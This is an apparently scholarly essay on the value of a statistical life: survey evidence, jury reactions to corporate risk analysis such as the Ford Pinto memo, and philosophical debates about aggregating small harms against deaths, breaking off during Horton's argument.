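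People can choose to drive and still say the roads should be safer without contradicting themselves. A driver chooses between making the trip and staying at home, given how dangerous the roads are. The survey asked about what society should do, since it defined a risk as acceptable if making it any lower would not be worth the cost. However, participants had to guess that cost, and someone who guesses that safer roads would cost little will naturally want them.

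### Dread and control

Fischhoff and his colleagues found that the nine scales mostly reflected two underlying qualities. The first, "dread risk", covered hazards that were catastrophic, usually fatal and frightening at a gut level. The second, "unknown risk", covered hazards that were new, involuntary, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In 2013 dread had more influence than before and was more closely tied to whether people had chosen the risk and could control it.

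On scales from 1 to 7, participants in the 2013 study rated nuclear power higher than motor vehicles for dread (5.3 against 2.6) and lower for control (2.2 against 4.4). They also rated nuclear power as the greater risk of death, although cars kill far more people.

Jones-Lee, one of the economists who developed the theory behind the VSL, thought policy should respect such differences. He argued that if people mind a death from a reactor more than a death from a natural disaster, governments should spend more to prevent it. That is reasonable if people know the risks are equal and still mind one of them more. It is harder to defend if they overestimate how many people reactors kill, and we can't tell from the ratings which is the case.

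### Putting a price on a risk in a survey

Surveys of this kind don't produce a VSL because respondents don't have to give anything up, so economists use two other methods. In contingent valuation, the researcher describes a reduction in risk and asks what the respondent would pay for it, or whether she would pay a given price. In a choice experiment, she chooses among options that differ in price, risk and other features, and the researcher infers from her choices how she trades money against risk.

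Both methods have an advantage over studies of behaviour because the researcher can tell people how large the risk is. Jones-Lee argued that market data are no better controlled than questionnaire answers, because buyers' beliefs vary in ways that nobody records.

The main check on the answers is whether the amount people say they would pay is proportional to the risk removed. When it isn't, a researcher can get a higher value of a statistical life (VSL) just by asking about a smaller reduction in risk.

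Bhattacharya, Alberini and Cropper (2007), in *The value of mortality risk reductions in Delhi, India*, ran this check with 1,200 commuters, nearly all of them men. Interviewers showed each commuter a grid of 100,000 squares, with red squares representing deaths. They asked what each commuter would pay for a pass to a pedestrian subway under a busy road, for a safer motorcycle helmet, and to live in a city with safer traffic. Half the sample heard about larger risk reductions than the other half.

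Across all three questions, doubling the risk reduction raised the payment by about 46%. Among university graduates, it rose by about 85%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 100% expected in theory. This suggests that people who are comfortable with numbers give more consistent answers.

The answers about helmets alone show less sensitivity to the size of the risk reduction. Commuters offered an average of 31 rupees for a helmet that would prevent four deaths per 100,000 riders, and 30 rupees for one that would prevent eight. Graduates offered 31 and 37 rupees. Much of the apparent sensitivity therefore comes from people offering more for the safer city, which removed the most risk but also differed from a helmet in other ways.

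About a fifth of the commuters would pay nothing in any of the three cases. Bhattacharya and her co-authors kept these answers because the people who gave them tended to have less exposure to traffic. Their preferred VSL estimate, adjusted for Indian prices, was $150,000 for a man who rides a motorcycle and travels as part of his job, and $46,000 for an otherwise similar man who does neither.

Hammitt and Tunçel (2023), in *Monetary values of increasing life expectancy*, described the benefit as extra days of life, which people may find easier to grasp than a tiny probability. They surveyed 1,052 Americans aged 20 to 69 about programmes that would add roughly 7, 18 or 28 days to their life expectancy. Each respondent saw a yearly or monthly price, payable for ten years. Those who accepted it then saw a price twice as high, and those who refused saw one half as high.

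Payments rose almost in proportion to the gain between 18 and 28 days, but much less than proportionally between 7 and 18. As a result, a year of life was worth about $830,000 when calculated from the shortest gain and $400,000 from the longest. These figures exclude respondents whose preferences among the programmes were circular, and the 15% of answers in which people turned down a programme even when it was free.

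### Jones-Lee's British surveys

Jones-Lee spent more than four decades trying to get better answers. Loomes and Sugden (2022), former colleagues of his, give a candid history of the results in *Michael Jones-Lee and the value of statistical life, health and safety*. In an early trial, he sent questionnaires to about 90 people and got 31 replies, mostly from academics. Their answers about safer airlines implied a VSL of £3.1 million, while those about living longer implied less than £54,000.

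In the early 1980s he and his colleagues surveyed a representative national sample for the Department of Transport. They asked respondents to choose between cutting one risk of death from 2 to 1 in 100,000 and cutting another from 20 to 15 in 100,000. The second cut is five times as large, but 47% chose the first, perhaps because halving a risk sounds better than reducing it by a quarter.

Another question concerned safety devices for a car whose driver faced a yearly risk of 10 in 100,000. About 47% of respondents offered the same amount, sometimes nothing, for a device that removed half the risk and one that removed a fifth of it. Another 11% offered more for the less effective device. The VSL was £1.21 million based on answers about the more effective device and £2.21 million based on answers about the less effective one. The type of question affected the VSL far more. A question about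 preventing 100 deaths a year gave £7.35 million, and one about paying higher local taxes gave £280,000.

Many of the respondents who were interviewed again a month later gave quite different answers, but the changes followed no consistent pattern. Errors like that can cancel out in a large sample, but a tendency to offer the same sum for any amount of safety doesn't, because it pushes everyone's answers in the same direction.

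The same problem appeared in a 1993 study of injuries. Of 395 people, 45% offered to pay the same amount to reduce the risk of a serious injury by 4 in 100,000 as by 12 in 100,000, even though the two questions came one after the other. The amounts respondents offered also implied that preventing an injury with full recovery in three to four months was worth more than £750,000, which was higher than the government's figure for preventing a death.

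Jones-Lee's team then switched to a "chained" method, which avoided asking people to price tiny probabilities. They first asked what a respondent would pay to be certain of avoiding a particular injury, then what extra risk of death she would accept from a treatment that might cure it. If she would pay £10,000 to avoid the injury and accept an extra 1 in 100 risk of death to be rid of it, her VSL is about £10,000 divided by 0.01, or £1 million.

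People found these questions easier and distinguished better between mild and severe injuries in their answers. But the team could also calculate a VSL by a longer method, linking a mild injury to a severe one and the severe one to death. On average, this gave a figure more than six times higher. They chose the shorter method, trimmed a couple of extreme answers and settled on £1 million, close to the £902,500 the government was already using.

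Put side by side, the surveys show how weakly payments respond to the size of the benefit:

| Survey | Benefits compared | Increase in benefit | Increase in average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues, helmets | 4 and 8 in 100,000 | 2 times | None |
| British survey, early 1980s, car safety devices | 2 and 5 in 100,000 | 2.5 times | About 1.4 times |
| British survey, 1993, serious injury | 4 and 12 in 100,000 | 3 times | About 1.2 times |
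| Hammitt and Tunçel | 7 and 18 days of life | 2.6 times | About 1.3 times |
| Hammitt and Tunçel | 18 and 28 days of life | 1.6 times | About 1.5 times |

Jones-Lee believed that people have "true" preferences, which they would report if they had good information and time to reflect. He thought better surveys would measure these preferences more accurately. Loomes and Sugden once shared that hope but have come to doubt that such consistent preferences exist.

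### Trade-offs during the pandemic

COVID-19 made trade-offs between deaths and other harms much less hypothetical. Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter (2020), in *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19*, asked a sample of Dutch adults to choose between ways of relaxing the lockdown, described only by their effects on outcomes such as deaths, incomes and schooling. To prevent one death, the average respondent would accept a lasting educational setback for 18 children, or a loss of more than 15% of net income for more than three years in 77 households.

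If each household had a net income of €40,000 (an invented figure), those losses would total at least €1.4 million. This isn't a value of a statistical life (VSL) in the usual sense, because respondents were mostly deciding about other people's lives and money. Older people, who were most at risk from the virus, were relatively reluctant to make the young pay for preventing deaths.

Alsan and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, surveyed more than 370,000 people in 15 countries. Many were willing to give up some civil liberties for better public health, especially if they were worried about their own health. That willingness fell as the pandemic went on and then levelled off, and it changed when people received new information. It doesn't show how much liberty people would give up to prevent a death, and a rate measured in the first weeks might not have lasted the year.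 The amount people would pay privately may be steadier. Hammitt and Tunçel found no overall difference in this amount between people surveyed in early 2020 and others surveyed a year later.

### Whether to trust answers or behaviour

Surveys and behaviour agree best on who values safety most. People with higher incomes generally offer more in surveys, as they do in markets, and the Delhi motorcyclists' higher payments make sense given their exposure. Some of the totals are also close, such as Hammitt and Tunçel's average of about $500,000 for a year of life and an estimate of $520,000 from US wages.

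That agreement depends on using the mean. In Hammitt and Tunçel's statistical model, a few people would pay very large sums, which makes the mean about 200 times the median. For an extra 18 days of life, the mean is about $2,100 a year and the median about $10. A simpler model gave a mean only about 25% lower, so the high mean is not just a product of the first model. But a government that set its VSL by the mean would spend far more than the typical respondent said she would pay.

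The clearest conflict between what people say and what they do is over driving, which they do constantly but call too dangerous. An individual's answers can also be a poor guide to their habits, as they were for seat belt use in Sweden.

People's behaviour may be no more consistent than their survey answers. Inconsistency shows up in surveys partly because researchers can ask the same person about two risks in a row. Researchers who study wages usually observe each worker in one job at a time, so they can't tell whether she would have demanded twice the pay for twice the danger. If people have no stable price for a small risk, neither their survey answers nor their choices reveal one.

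Surveys are better evidence than behaviour of whether people would accept a risk once they know about it, and of which risks they want the government to reduce. Behaviour better shows how much people will actually give up, provided they knew the danger and had a real alternative, as many re-enlisting soldiers did. Neither gives a precise value of a statistical life (VSL) for ordinary small risks.

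Jones-Lee's respondents gave answers too inconsistent to settle the right value of a statistical life (VSL) for British transport, but the answers were still useful because they let him make a good case that the official figure was too low. He concluded that the VSL should be at least £600,000 in 1987 prices, and probably well over £1 million. The government chose £500,000.

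## How people react when deaths are accepted knowingly

People who take small risks every day often condemn anyone who openly weighs deaths against money. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages (money meant to punish the company, on top of compensation) after a fire severely burned passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The award was later cut to about $1 billion. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) thinks the jury was so harsh partly because the company had compared the cost of changing the design with the value of preventing burns. Yet car buyers make a similar comparison. Viscusi points out that millions of people pay extra for antilock brakes and side air bags, but few value safety enough to buy a tank-like Hummer.

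If people knowingly accept small risks of death to save money, it is odd that they punish a company for making the same trade. Either they don't accept the risks, or they object to something else about what the company did.

### The Ford Pinto memo

The best-known example is the Ford Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) told readers that Ford had put off inexpensive improvements for eight years because a cost-benefit analysis showed they weren't profitable. The magazine printed the calculation from a Ford memo in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

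Benefits: 180 deaths × $200,000 + 180 serious burns × $67,000 + 2,100 vehicles × $700 = $49.5 million

Costs: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

In the popular version, Ford looked at these totals and decided to let Pinto owners burn. Academics have repeated this story, including the psychologist MacCoun in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*.

In 1991 the legal scholar Gary Schwartz showed that this story is wrong in several ways, which Simons summarises in *Negligence*. The calculation dates from 1973 and covered all cars sold in the United States in a typical year, not just Pintos. It concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and the heading in Mother Jones' own reprint mentions the rollover test. A federal agency had supplied the $200,000 figure. Ford had prepared the memo for the safety regulator, NHTSA, to argue against a proposed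 rule on fuel leaks, and did not rely on the calculation when it decided against strengthening the Pinto's tank.

The $200,000 consisted mostly of lost earnings, as in the old human capital method. With the memo's other figures unchanged, the rollover rule's benefits would have exceeded its costs if preventing a death had been valued at more than about $690,000. That is roughly $4 million in 2019 dollars, half of Banzhaf's central estimate of the VSL. People were poorer in 1973 and might have paid less for safety, but a modern analyst could easily have favoured the rule.

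Simons notes that Ford could still be responsible for putting the tank in such a vulnerable place, whatever a later repair would have cost. In the main Pinto lawsuit, jurors heard evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the tank was weak and had delayed cheap repairs to save money. They awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

The Pinto also wasn't unusually deadly overall. According to Schwartz's *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), its total death rate was 8.7% below the average for cars of its size in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976. But from 1975 to 1980, its rate of deaths in rear-end accidents with fire was about 22% higher than that of other small cars. That comparison is rough, because the other cars included the Volkswagen Beetle, which had no fuel tank at the back.

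### Taboo trade-offs

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) report laboratory studies of this kind of anger. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as too important to compare with ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another. They caution that people's actual choices may not live up to the sacred values their community professes.

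In their first experiment, they asked 127 students from campus political groups how they felt about various purchases. Buying things like organs, votes or the right to adopt an orphan provoked much more outrage (an average score of 4.48) than buying food or a house (2.68). But libertarians were hardly bothered by either, so people's politics strongly affect what they regard as taboo.

The second experiment is closer to the question of risk. Each of 228 participants read about Robert, a hospital administrator who could save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the transplant would cost $1 million that the hospital could otherwise spend on things like better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, there was one liver and another boy who needed it just as badly. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly,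 or found it very difficult and thought about it for a long time. Participants then rated his decision, and Tetlock and colleagues combined the ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7:

| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Money or Johnny: he keeps the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Money or Johnny: he saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
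| Two boys: he saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Two boys: he saves Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Participants thought better of Robert for taking his time when he had to choose between two children, but worse of him for taking his time when the choice was between a child and money, even if he then saved the child. The outcome for Johnny was the same however long Robert took, so participants must have been judging Robert's thinking as well as his decision.

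Participants who read the taboo version were also more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that just thinking about such a trade made people feel tainted and want to make up for it. But they acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the story made people more aware of the need for medical resources.

The experiment has an important limitation here, because Johnny is an identified child who will die without treatment. Someone could be appalled by Robert and still support a hospital budget that slightly raises every patient's risk. But Robert doesn't work for shareholders, and the money he saves goes to other hospital needs, so people evidently can object to this kind of trade without suspecting corporate greed.

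### Mock jurors and corporate risk analysis

In an experiment, Viscusi gave almost 500 jury-eligible people a case about a car accident. In some versions the manufacturer had analysed the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before deciding against it, and in others it had done no such analysis. The versions also differed in the kind of analysis and the value the company placed on a life.

Jurors were more likely to award punitive damages against a company that had done a cost-benefit analysis, even when the analysis was sound and showed that the safety improvement cost more than it was worth. They awarded larger sums when the company used a higher value for life, as government agencies do. Viscusi explains this as anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on whatever number is at hand. A juror who wants to send the company a message may choose a sum above the company's own figure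 for a life, so a company that values life more highly pays more. In a later article in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) also found that awards depended on how the analysis was presented at trial.

Viscusi thinks hindsight is part of the problem. Before an accident, a company compares the cost of repairing every car with a small chance of death in each, but afterwards jurors may compare the price of one part with one person's death. In a 1994 accident, a six-year-old boy died after the rear door of a Chrysler minivan opened, and a jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. The part that might have kept the door shut would have cost 50 cents per vehicle, plus $100,000 for tooling.

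MacCoun replies that hindsight can't explain the main result. Everyone in the experiment knew the accident had happened, and the versions differed only in how the company had reached its decision. Hindsight might have made jurors too harsh on all the companies, but something else made them harsher on those that had done an analysis.

The jurors may have been trying to follow the law. Judges often tell jurors considering punitive damages to ask whether the company knew about the danger, and a written risk analysis is good evidence that it did. If so, the jurors weren't necessarily objecting to putting a price on life. The result would still worry Viscusi, because it gives companies a reason not to study the dangers of their products.

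*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) describes a related experiment by Viscusi that shows how far jurors depart from cost-benefit analysis. An airline declined to spend $2,000 on repairing a cargo door. The expected loss without the repair was $1,500 in every version of the case, but the risk varied from a 1 in 10 chance of losing $15,000 of property to a one-in-a-million chance of an accident that would kill 290 people and cost $1.5 billion. The airline wasn't careless by the usual economic standard, yet 84% of participants voted for punitive damages. The share was 74% to 78% when only property was lost and 95% to 96% when people died.

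Viscusi regards these votes as mistakes, but Feigenson thinks they may reflect different values. A juror could reasonably believe that a company should prevent a foreseeable accident unless the cost is far out of proportion to the risk, and $2,000 is not far above $1,500. About 90 judges also considered the airline cases. Viscusi (2000), in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found them less prone to error than jurors, but about 30% of them voted to punish the airline, and 69% did so in the case with 290 deaths.

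Real juries award punitive damages far less often than the experiments would suggest. Feigenson cites a study of 74 US counties in which juries awarded them in 4.5% of civil cases that reached a verdict. That figure covers every kind of civil case, including many where nobody would expect such an award, so it doesn't contradict the experiments, but it is a reason for caution in applying their percentages to real trials.

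### Identified and statistical victims

Jurors in an accident case always consider a particular victim, whereas the company's analysts had only a statistic. Schelling's prediction about the six-year-old girl suggests that this difference might strongly affect how people react, though whether it should is a separate moral question.

In the most famous test, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then invited them to give some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, perhaps because the statistics dampened their sympathy for Rokia.

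Later evidence is much weaker. A 2016 review by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined many such experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) repeated parts of the Rokia study with about 1,000 people and found no effect. The donations were hypothetical, so the original result might still hold with real money. Another large replication attempt also failed. It repeated a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov that compared one sick child with a group of eight.

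These studies are about charity, and they vary several things at once. Rokia has a name, an age and a story, while the statistics describe a vast problem that a small donation can hardly affect. An earlier study by Karen Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) tried to separate the possible causes and found that the most important was the proportion of people at risk who could be saved, which is usually one out of one for an identified victim. This fits the British survey in which many people preferred halving a small risk to making a larger cut in a bigger one.

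Small and Loewenstein (2003) ran an experiment that is a closer parallel to risk policy. They asked people to donate towards a house for a poor family. People gave more if the charity had already chosen the family than if it was about to choose, although they learned nothing about the family in either case. The two failed replications didn't test this version. Still, the effect of sympathy for an identified victim is too uncertain to explain the anger at companies that weigh deaths against money. It also can't explain why Viscusi's jurors treated companies differently, since all the jurors read about an accident that had already happened.

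### Is the condemnation a mistake?

In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people condemn these companies because they misapply a good rule of thumb, "do not knowingly cause a human death". The rule usually works well, because someone who knows that an act will kill is usually doing something terrible. But any product with enough users will kill somebody, so a company that has estimated the deaths breaks the rule even when it makes an ordinary business decision.

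Sunstein illustrates this with two companies that each have ten million customers and could each remove the danger from their product for $100 million. One knows that its product will kill ten customers, and the other knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Sunstein predicts that people would punish the first company more severely, although the two have done the same thing. He had no data on this pair of cases, but the prediction is plausible, and punishing the companies differently would be hard to defend.

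The reactions of MacCoun's students provide some support for Sunstein. Many rolled their eyes or scowled at economic valuations of life but struggled to explain why, and most admitted that policy analysts need such valuations. Keating (2019), in *Between absolutism and efficiency*, explains their reactions more sympathetically. He thinks the students were right that a person's life matters in a way that its market price doesn't capture, but that they couldn't defend this view because they assumed the only alternative to pricing lives was to forbid every trade-off. Keating argues that a society can make trade-offs while giving safety more weight than ordinary goods.

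People may also be responding to facts that a cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Unlike a driver who takes a risk to save time, a carmaker that leaves out a safer part puts the risk on its customers and other road users, and it keeps the savings unless it lowers the price. If it doesn't disclose the danger, customers can't refuse the trade or ask for a discount. In the minivan case, the family's lawyers accused Chrysler of concealing the defect as well as calculating what it would cost to fix. Viscusi's own defence of corporate trade-offs relies on informed customers, because companies learn from their choices how much safety they want. Someone can therefore consistently accept the ordinary risks of driving and condemn a company for hiding a similar risk.

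Robert's case shows that private profit can't be the whole explanation, but it doesn't settle whether the reaction is a mistake. Participants disliked him for hesitating before he saved Johnny. They may have applied a crude rule against comparing lives with money, or they may have sensibly inferred that a man who finds this choice difficult doesn't care enough about his patients.

The larger awards against companies that valued life more highly look like the clearest mistake, since a company that cares more about safety surely deserves less punishment, but the mistake may lie in the dollar amount rather than the moral judgement. Feigenson describes a study that grouped individual answers about ten accident cases into simulated juries. The juries agreed closely about how outrageous each company's behaviour was, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.89, but the correlation between their dollar awards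 was only 0.42. Jurors who can't easily turn outrage into dollars will tend to borrow any figure they have seen, including the value the company itself placed on a life.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to keep the company's calculation the same and vary how it treated buyers. Some participants would read that the company disclosed the risk and cut the price, and others that it hid the risk and kept the savings. If disclosure and a lower price removed most of the anger, people would be objecting mainly to how the company treated its customers. If the anger stayed the same, Sunstein's explanation would look much stronger. Neither Tetlock's hospital experiment nor Viscusi's car case varied disclosure or price.

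## Does accepting higher speed limits mean trading lives for convenience?

Most people would be appalled by someone who let a person die to spare any number of strangers a headache. Most people also think a country may set its highway speed limit above 50 mph, even though a lower limit would save lives and its main drawback would be longer trips. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) argues that these two opinions conflict. His argument rests on a moral judgement about speed limits, so it doesn't depend on whether any legislature weighed the deaths.

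The dispute is about aggregation, or whether small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large loss to one. Cost-benefit analysis adds up such benefits without limit. In Ashenfelter and Greenstone's study, drivers saved 125,000 hours per death, which equals 1.5 million faster trips if each trip was five minutes shorter. If no number of faster trips can outweigh a death, governments need a different defence of the higher limit.

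### From one death to many headaches

Norcross writes mainly for consequentialists, who judge an act only by how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. He asks whether they should accept "life for headaches", the claim that there is some finite number of headaches that would make it permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent them.

His first argument for it goes through a series of injuries. A sprained ankle is worse than a mild headache, but one sprain is not worse than billions of headaches. In the same way, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation, and enough mutilations are worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then enough headaches are worse than one death.

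Someone could stop the series by saying that death is worse than any number of lesser injuries. But that implies one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross doubts anyone can seriously believe.

A non-consequentialist could accept this ranking and still refuse to kill. That refusal would protect the innocent person, but it wouldn't settle what a government should do about road deaths, which governments are usually criticized for failing to prevent.

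### Eight possible differences

Norcross uses speed limits to show that "life for headaches" is less strange than it sounds. Most people think there is no duty to impose a national speed limit of 50 mph or less, a view he calls "lives for convenience". Anyone who accepts this view but rejects life for headaches must identify a moral difference between the two, and Norcross examines eight possibilities.

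Nobody can tell which victims of a higher speed limit would otherwise have lived. Norcross argues that this doesn't make their deaths more acceptable, using the example of a governor who learns that a handful of New Yorkers have survived a disaster. In one version, soldiers find the survivors, write down their names and kill them. In the other, the governor has a hydrogen bomb dropped on the city and never learns who they were. Not knowing the victims' names clearly doesn't make the bombing any better.

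There may not even be a fact about who would have lived. Norcross imagines two prisoners, Smith and Jones, in cells connected to a canister of poison gas. Just before noon, a computer will generate a truly random number that closes the vent to one cell. The vice president unplugs the computer first, and both men die. Although there is no fact about which man would have lived, the vice president has still done something as bad as killing one person. It also makes no difference if the victims haven't been chosen yet. A Texas law to execute two randomly chosen voters would be no better if they were picked tomorrow instead of today.

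These replies answer arguments that rest only on ignorance or indeterminacy. However, the Texan voters get nothing in return for their risk, while most people exposed to fast traffic also travel in it.

Even if voters chose the higher limits, many of the victims didn't consent to them. Norcross points out that only about 39% of eligible Americans voted in the 1994 congressional elections, that children can't vote, and that speed limits weren't a campaign issue. Some victims probably voted for candidates who wanted lower limits. A defender of democracy could say that a fair vote binds people who voted for the losing side or didn't vote, but few would think a fair vote could authorise killing someone to cure headaches.

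Norcross has two replies to the objection that the victims may have benefited from faster travel themselves. The better one is that some victims are pedestrians, and some die from exhaust fumes without ever going near a car. The other is that killing a headache sufferer would be no more acceptable if she were cured first. That is true, but she would prefer to keep her headache and live, whereas a driver who gains an hour for a tiny added risk may be better off on the whole, judged before anyone knows who will crash.

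Drivers also choose to take the risk. Norcross replies that child passengers and victims of pollution don't, and that many adults can reach shops and doctors only by road. His reply works for those groups, so anyone who appeals to choice still has to explain why a higher limit is acceptable when it kills children.

A higher speed limit might not kill anyone. Norcross compares this with shooting someone in the head at close range, or making her play Russian roulette with a thousand-chamber revolver that has one empty chamber. Both acts are wrong even though she might survive, so an act can be wrong without making death certain. But the revolver gives one person a 99.9% chance of dying, whereas a higher speed limit makes it nearly certain that somebody will die while giving each person only a small risk. Much of the later debate is about whether this difference matters.

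The distinction people usually cite is between killing and letting die. Norcross replies that if killing is only a finite number of times worse, enough extra beneficiaries can justify it. Suppose 1.5 million faster trips justify letting one person die, and killing is 100 times worse. Then 150 million faster trips would justify a killing. To avoid this conclusion, killing one person would have to be worse than letting any number die, including everyone on Earth. He gives the same answer to people who stress that governments foresee road deaths but don't intend them.

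He tests both distinctions with the case of Jane, who can stop a bomb from destroying all life only by shooting Dick, an absent-minded man who has wandered near the trigger. She should shoot, even though that would be intentionally killing Dick, while not shooting would only be letting everyone die.

This leaves a gap, because a person might allow killing to prevent a catastrophe but never to save time, and deny that the two permissions combine as the arithmetic assumes. Norcross has another example that answers this person better. Fred is rushing to catch a train with the only cure for a town's headaches when he passes a baby drowning in a pond. If he goes on, he doesn't kill the baby or intend her death, yet leaving her seems about as bad as trading a life for relief from headaches. So these distinctions can't explain most of the reaction.

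Except in the last pair, Norcross mostly tests the differences separately, and they may matter more together. Suppose five million people have headaches, and a pill will cure them but kill one of them at random. Everyone knows the odds and chooses to take it, and nobody wants anyone to die. Many people would allow the pill. Norcross could reply that this trades one life for relief from almost five million headaches, which is the trade he set out to defend. His opponent could say that informed consent and a shared benefit make the pill acceptable, and that the number of headaches is irrelevant. On the roads, consent is only partly informed and the benefit only partly shared.

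### Are the limits simply too high?

Some readers told Norcross that he had instead convinced them that the country ought to have a 50 mph limit. He answers that the same reasoning would support a limit of 40 mph, then 30 mph, and then abolishing private cars, and that very few people would go that far.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because slowing traffic does more than inconvenience people once it keeps them from jobs or delays ambulances. Someone who refuses to trade lives for convenience could therefore stop lowering speed limits well before traffic was abolished. Wales has gone some way in this direction with its default limit of 20 mph. Even so, a consistent objector would have to forbid many ordinary trips. Lazar's *Limited Aggregation and Risk* gives the example of driving to a shop for popcorn and chocolate, which puts other people at some risk for almost no benefit.

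It is also unclear how many people hold the view that Norcross attributes to most people. AAA Foundation's *Attitudes towards Speeding* (2026) reports that most US drivers acknowledge that excessive speed makes crashes more likely and more severe, but that speeding remains widely accepted. That fits his premise, though drivers may tolerate speeding without thinking it morally justified. The Americans who wanted driving to be five to eight times safer might well reject his premise if they saw the likely death toll.

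### The argument from risk

A year later Norcross offered a shorter argument that doesn't need speed limits. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, compares three outcomes, other things being equal:

1. One person dies.
2. Five million people each bear a one-in-a-million risk of death.
3. Five million people each have a moderate headache for 24 hours.

He says one death is better than the five million risks. Those risks amount to five expected deaths, and if they are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least two people will die. He also says the risks are better than the headaches, so by transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches.

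The second comparison looks like an ordinary choice about a micromort, a one-in-a-million risk of death. At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, a micromort is valued at $10, so anyone who would pay more than $10 to get rid of a day-long headache should prefer the risk to the headache. Many people would also drive a few miles to buy painkillers, though the drive carries only a small fraction of a micromort.

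Everyday behaviour therefore matters more to this argument than to the one about speed limits. Kowalczyk (2024), in *A new puzzle for limited aggregation*, notes that the philosopher Larry Temkin has considered the view that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking to avoid a minor harm. People's behaviour counts against that view, but only to the extent that they know the risks they take.

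### Rejecting transitivity

Both arguments fail if "better than" isn't transitive. Temkin defends this possibility with a series of very long lives. The first contains two years of excruciating torture. The next contains four years of somewhat milder pain, and each later life doubles the duration and slightly reduces the intensity. Each life seems worse than the one before it. Yet the last life, which contains only a mild hangnail, seems better than the first.

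Norcross replies that nobody can judge the last comparison. With 25 lives in the series, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years. Two years of torture in a life that long is proportionally like 2.6 minutes in a life of 80 years.

Norcross also describes what could happen if transitivity failed. A trolley driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion mild headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another choice would have been better. This is a serious problem for denying transitivity, although a philosopher who believes in genuine moral dilemmas might accept it. Norcross's doubts about hangnails don't rule out other counterexamples to transitivity.

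### Limits on adding up claims

A more popular reply allows aggregation only when the harms are fairly close in size, so enough lost legs can outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can. Philosophers call this limited or partial aggregation, and Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve are among those who have developed it.

Voorhoeve's test, as Lazar explains it, depends on what each person would have to give up to save a stranger's life. You would have to put up with a headache, so your headache doesn't count against the stranger's life, and neither does anyone else's. You wouldn't have to give up your legs, so lost legs do count and can add up.

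This rule blocks the series from headaches to death, but it produces circular choices. Kowalczyk imagines a captain with enough medicine for only one of three islands. Without it, one person will die on the first island, 1,000 people will each lose an arm on the second, and a million people will each lose a finger on the third. If an arm is close enough to a life and a finger is close enough to an arm, but a finger is not close enough to a life, the captain should save the arms over the life, the fingers over the arms, and the life over the fingers.

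A defender can say that these are rules about whom to help, and that such rules needn't match a ranking of outcomes. Horton (2021), in *Partial aggregation in ethics*, considers the two kinds of view separately and finds problems with both. Lazar proposes that the options tie when the claims form a circle, and that the captain may then do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

Limited aggregation also has to deal with risk. A small chance of death can't count as much as certain death, or nobody could drive to the shops. One approach is to judge ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand. Another is to judge ex post, by what happens to each person in the end. Applied to Norcross's three outcomes, these approaches reject different steps:

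| View | One death is better than five million small risks | The small risks are better than five million headaches | One death is better than five million headaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norcross | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | No | Yes | No |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Yes | No | No |
| Lazar's conditions | Yes | Yes | No |

The ex ante view permits the headache sufferers' gamble because each of them faces only a tiny risk. But it also implies that we should save one person from certain death even if this causes five expected deaths, because nobody else's risk is close to his. The ex post view avoids this conclusion by counting the deaths that will almost certainly happen. As a result, it rules out the gamble even if all five million people want it.

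Lazar wants to avoid both results and sets four conditions for an acceptable theory. It should add up risks of similar harms, however small each risk is. It should not let minor harms outweigh a high risk of death to one person, but should let them outweigh a low risk. It should also sometimes allow a long series of low risks for minor benefits, even when somebody will probably die in the end. These conditions fit ordinary opinion well, including opinion about roads, but anyone who accepts them must allow both of Norcross's steps and reject his conclusion, which requires choices that aren't transitive.

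### Horton's challenge

Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that risk defeats every version of partial aggregation. Wu restates the argument in *Aggregation and Reductio* using an enormous number of people, N.

Suppose you can cure one person's headache by snapping your fingers, with a 1 in N chance that someone else dies. You may snap, just as you may drive to fetch someone an aspirin. Now suppose that one snap would cure N headaches and certainly kill one person chosen at random from N others. Under limited aggregation, you must not snap in this second case.

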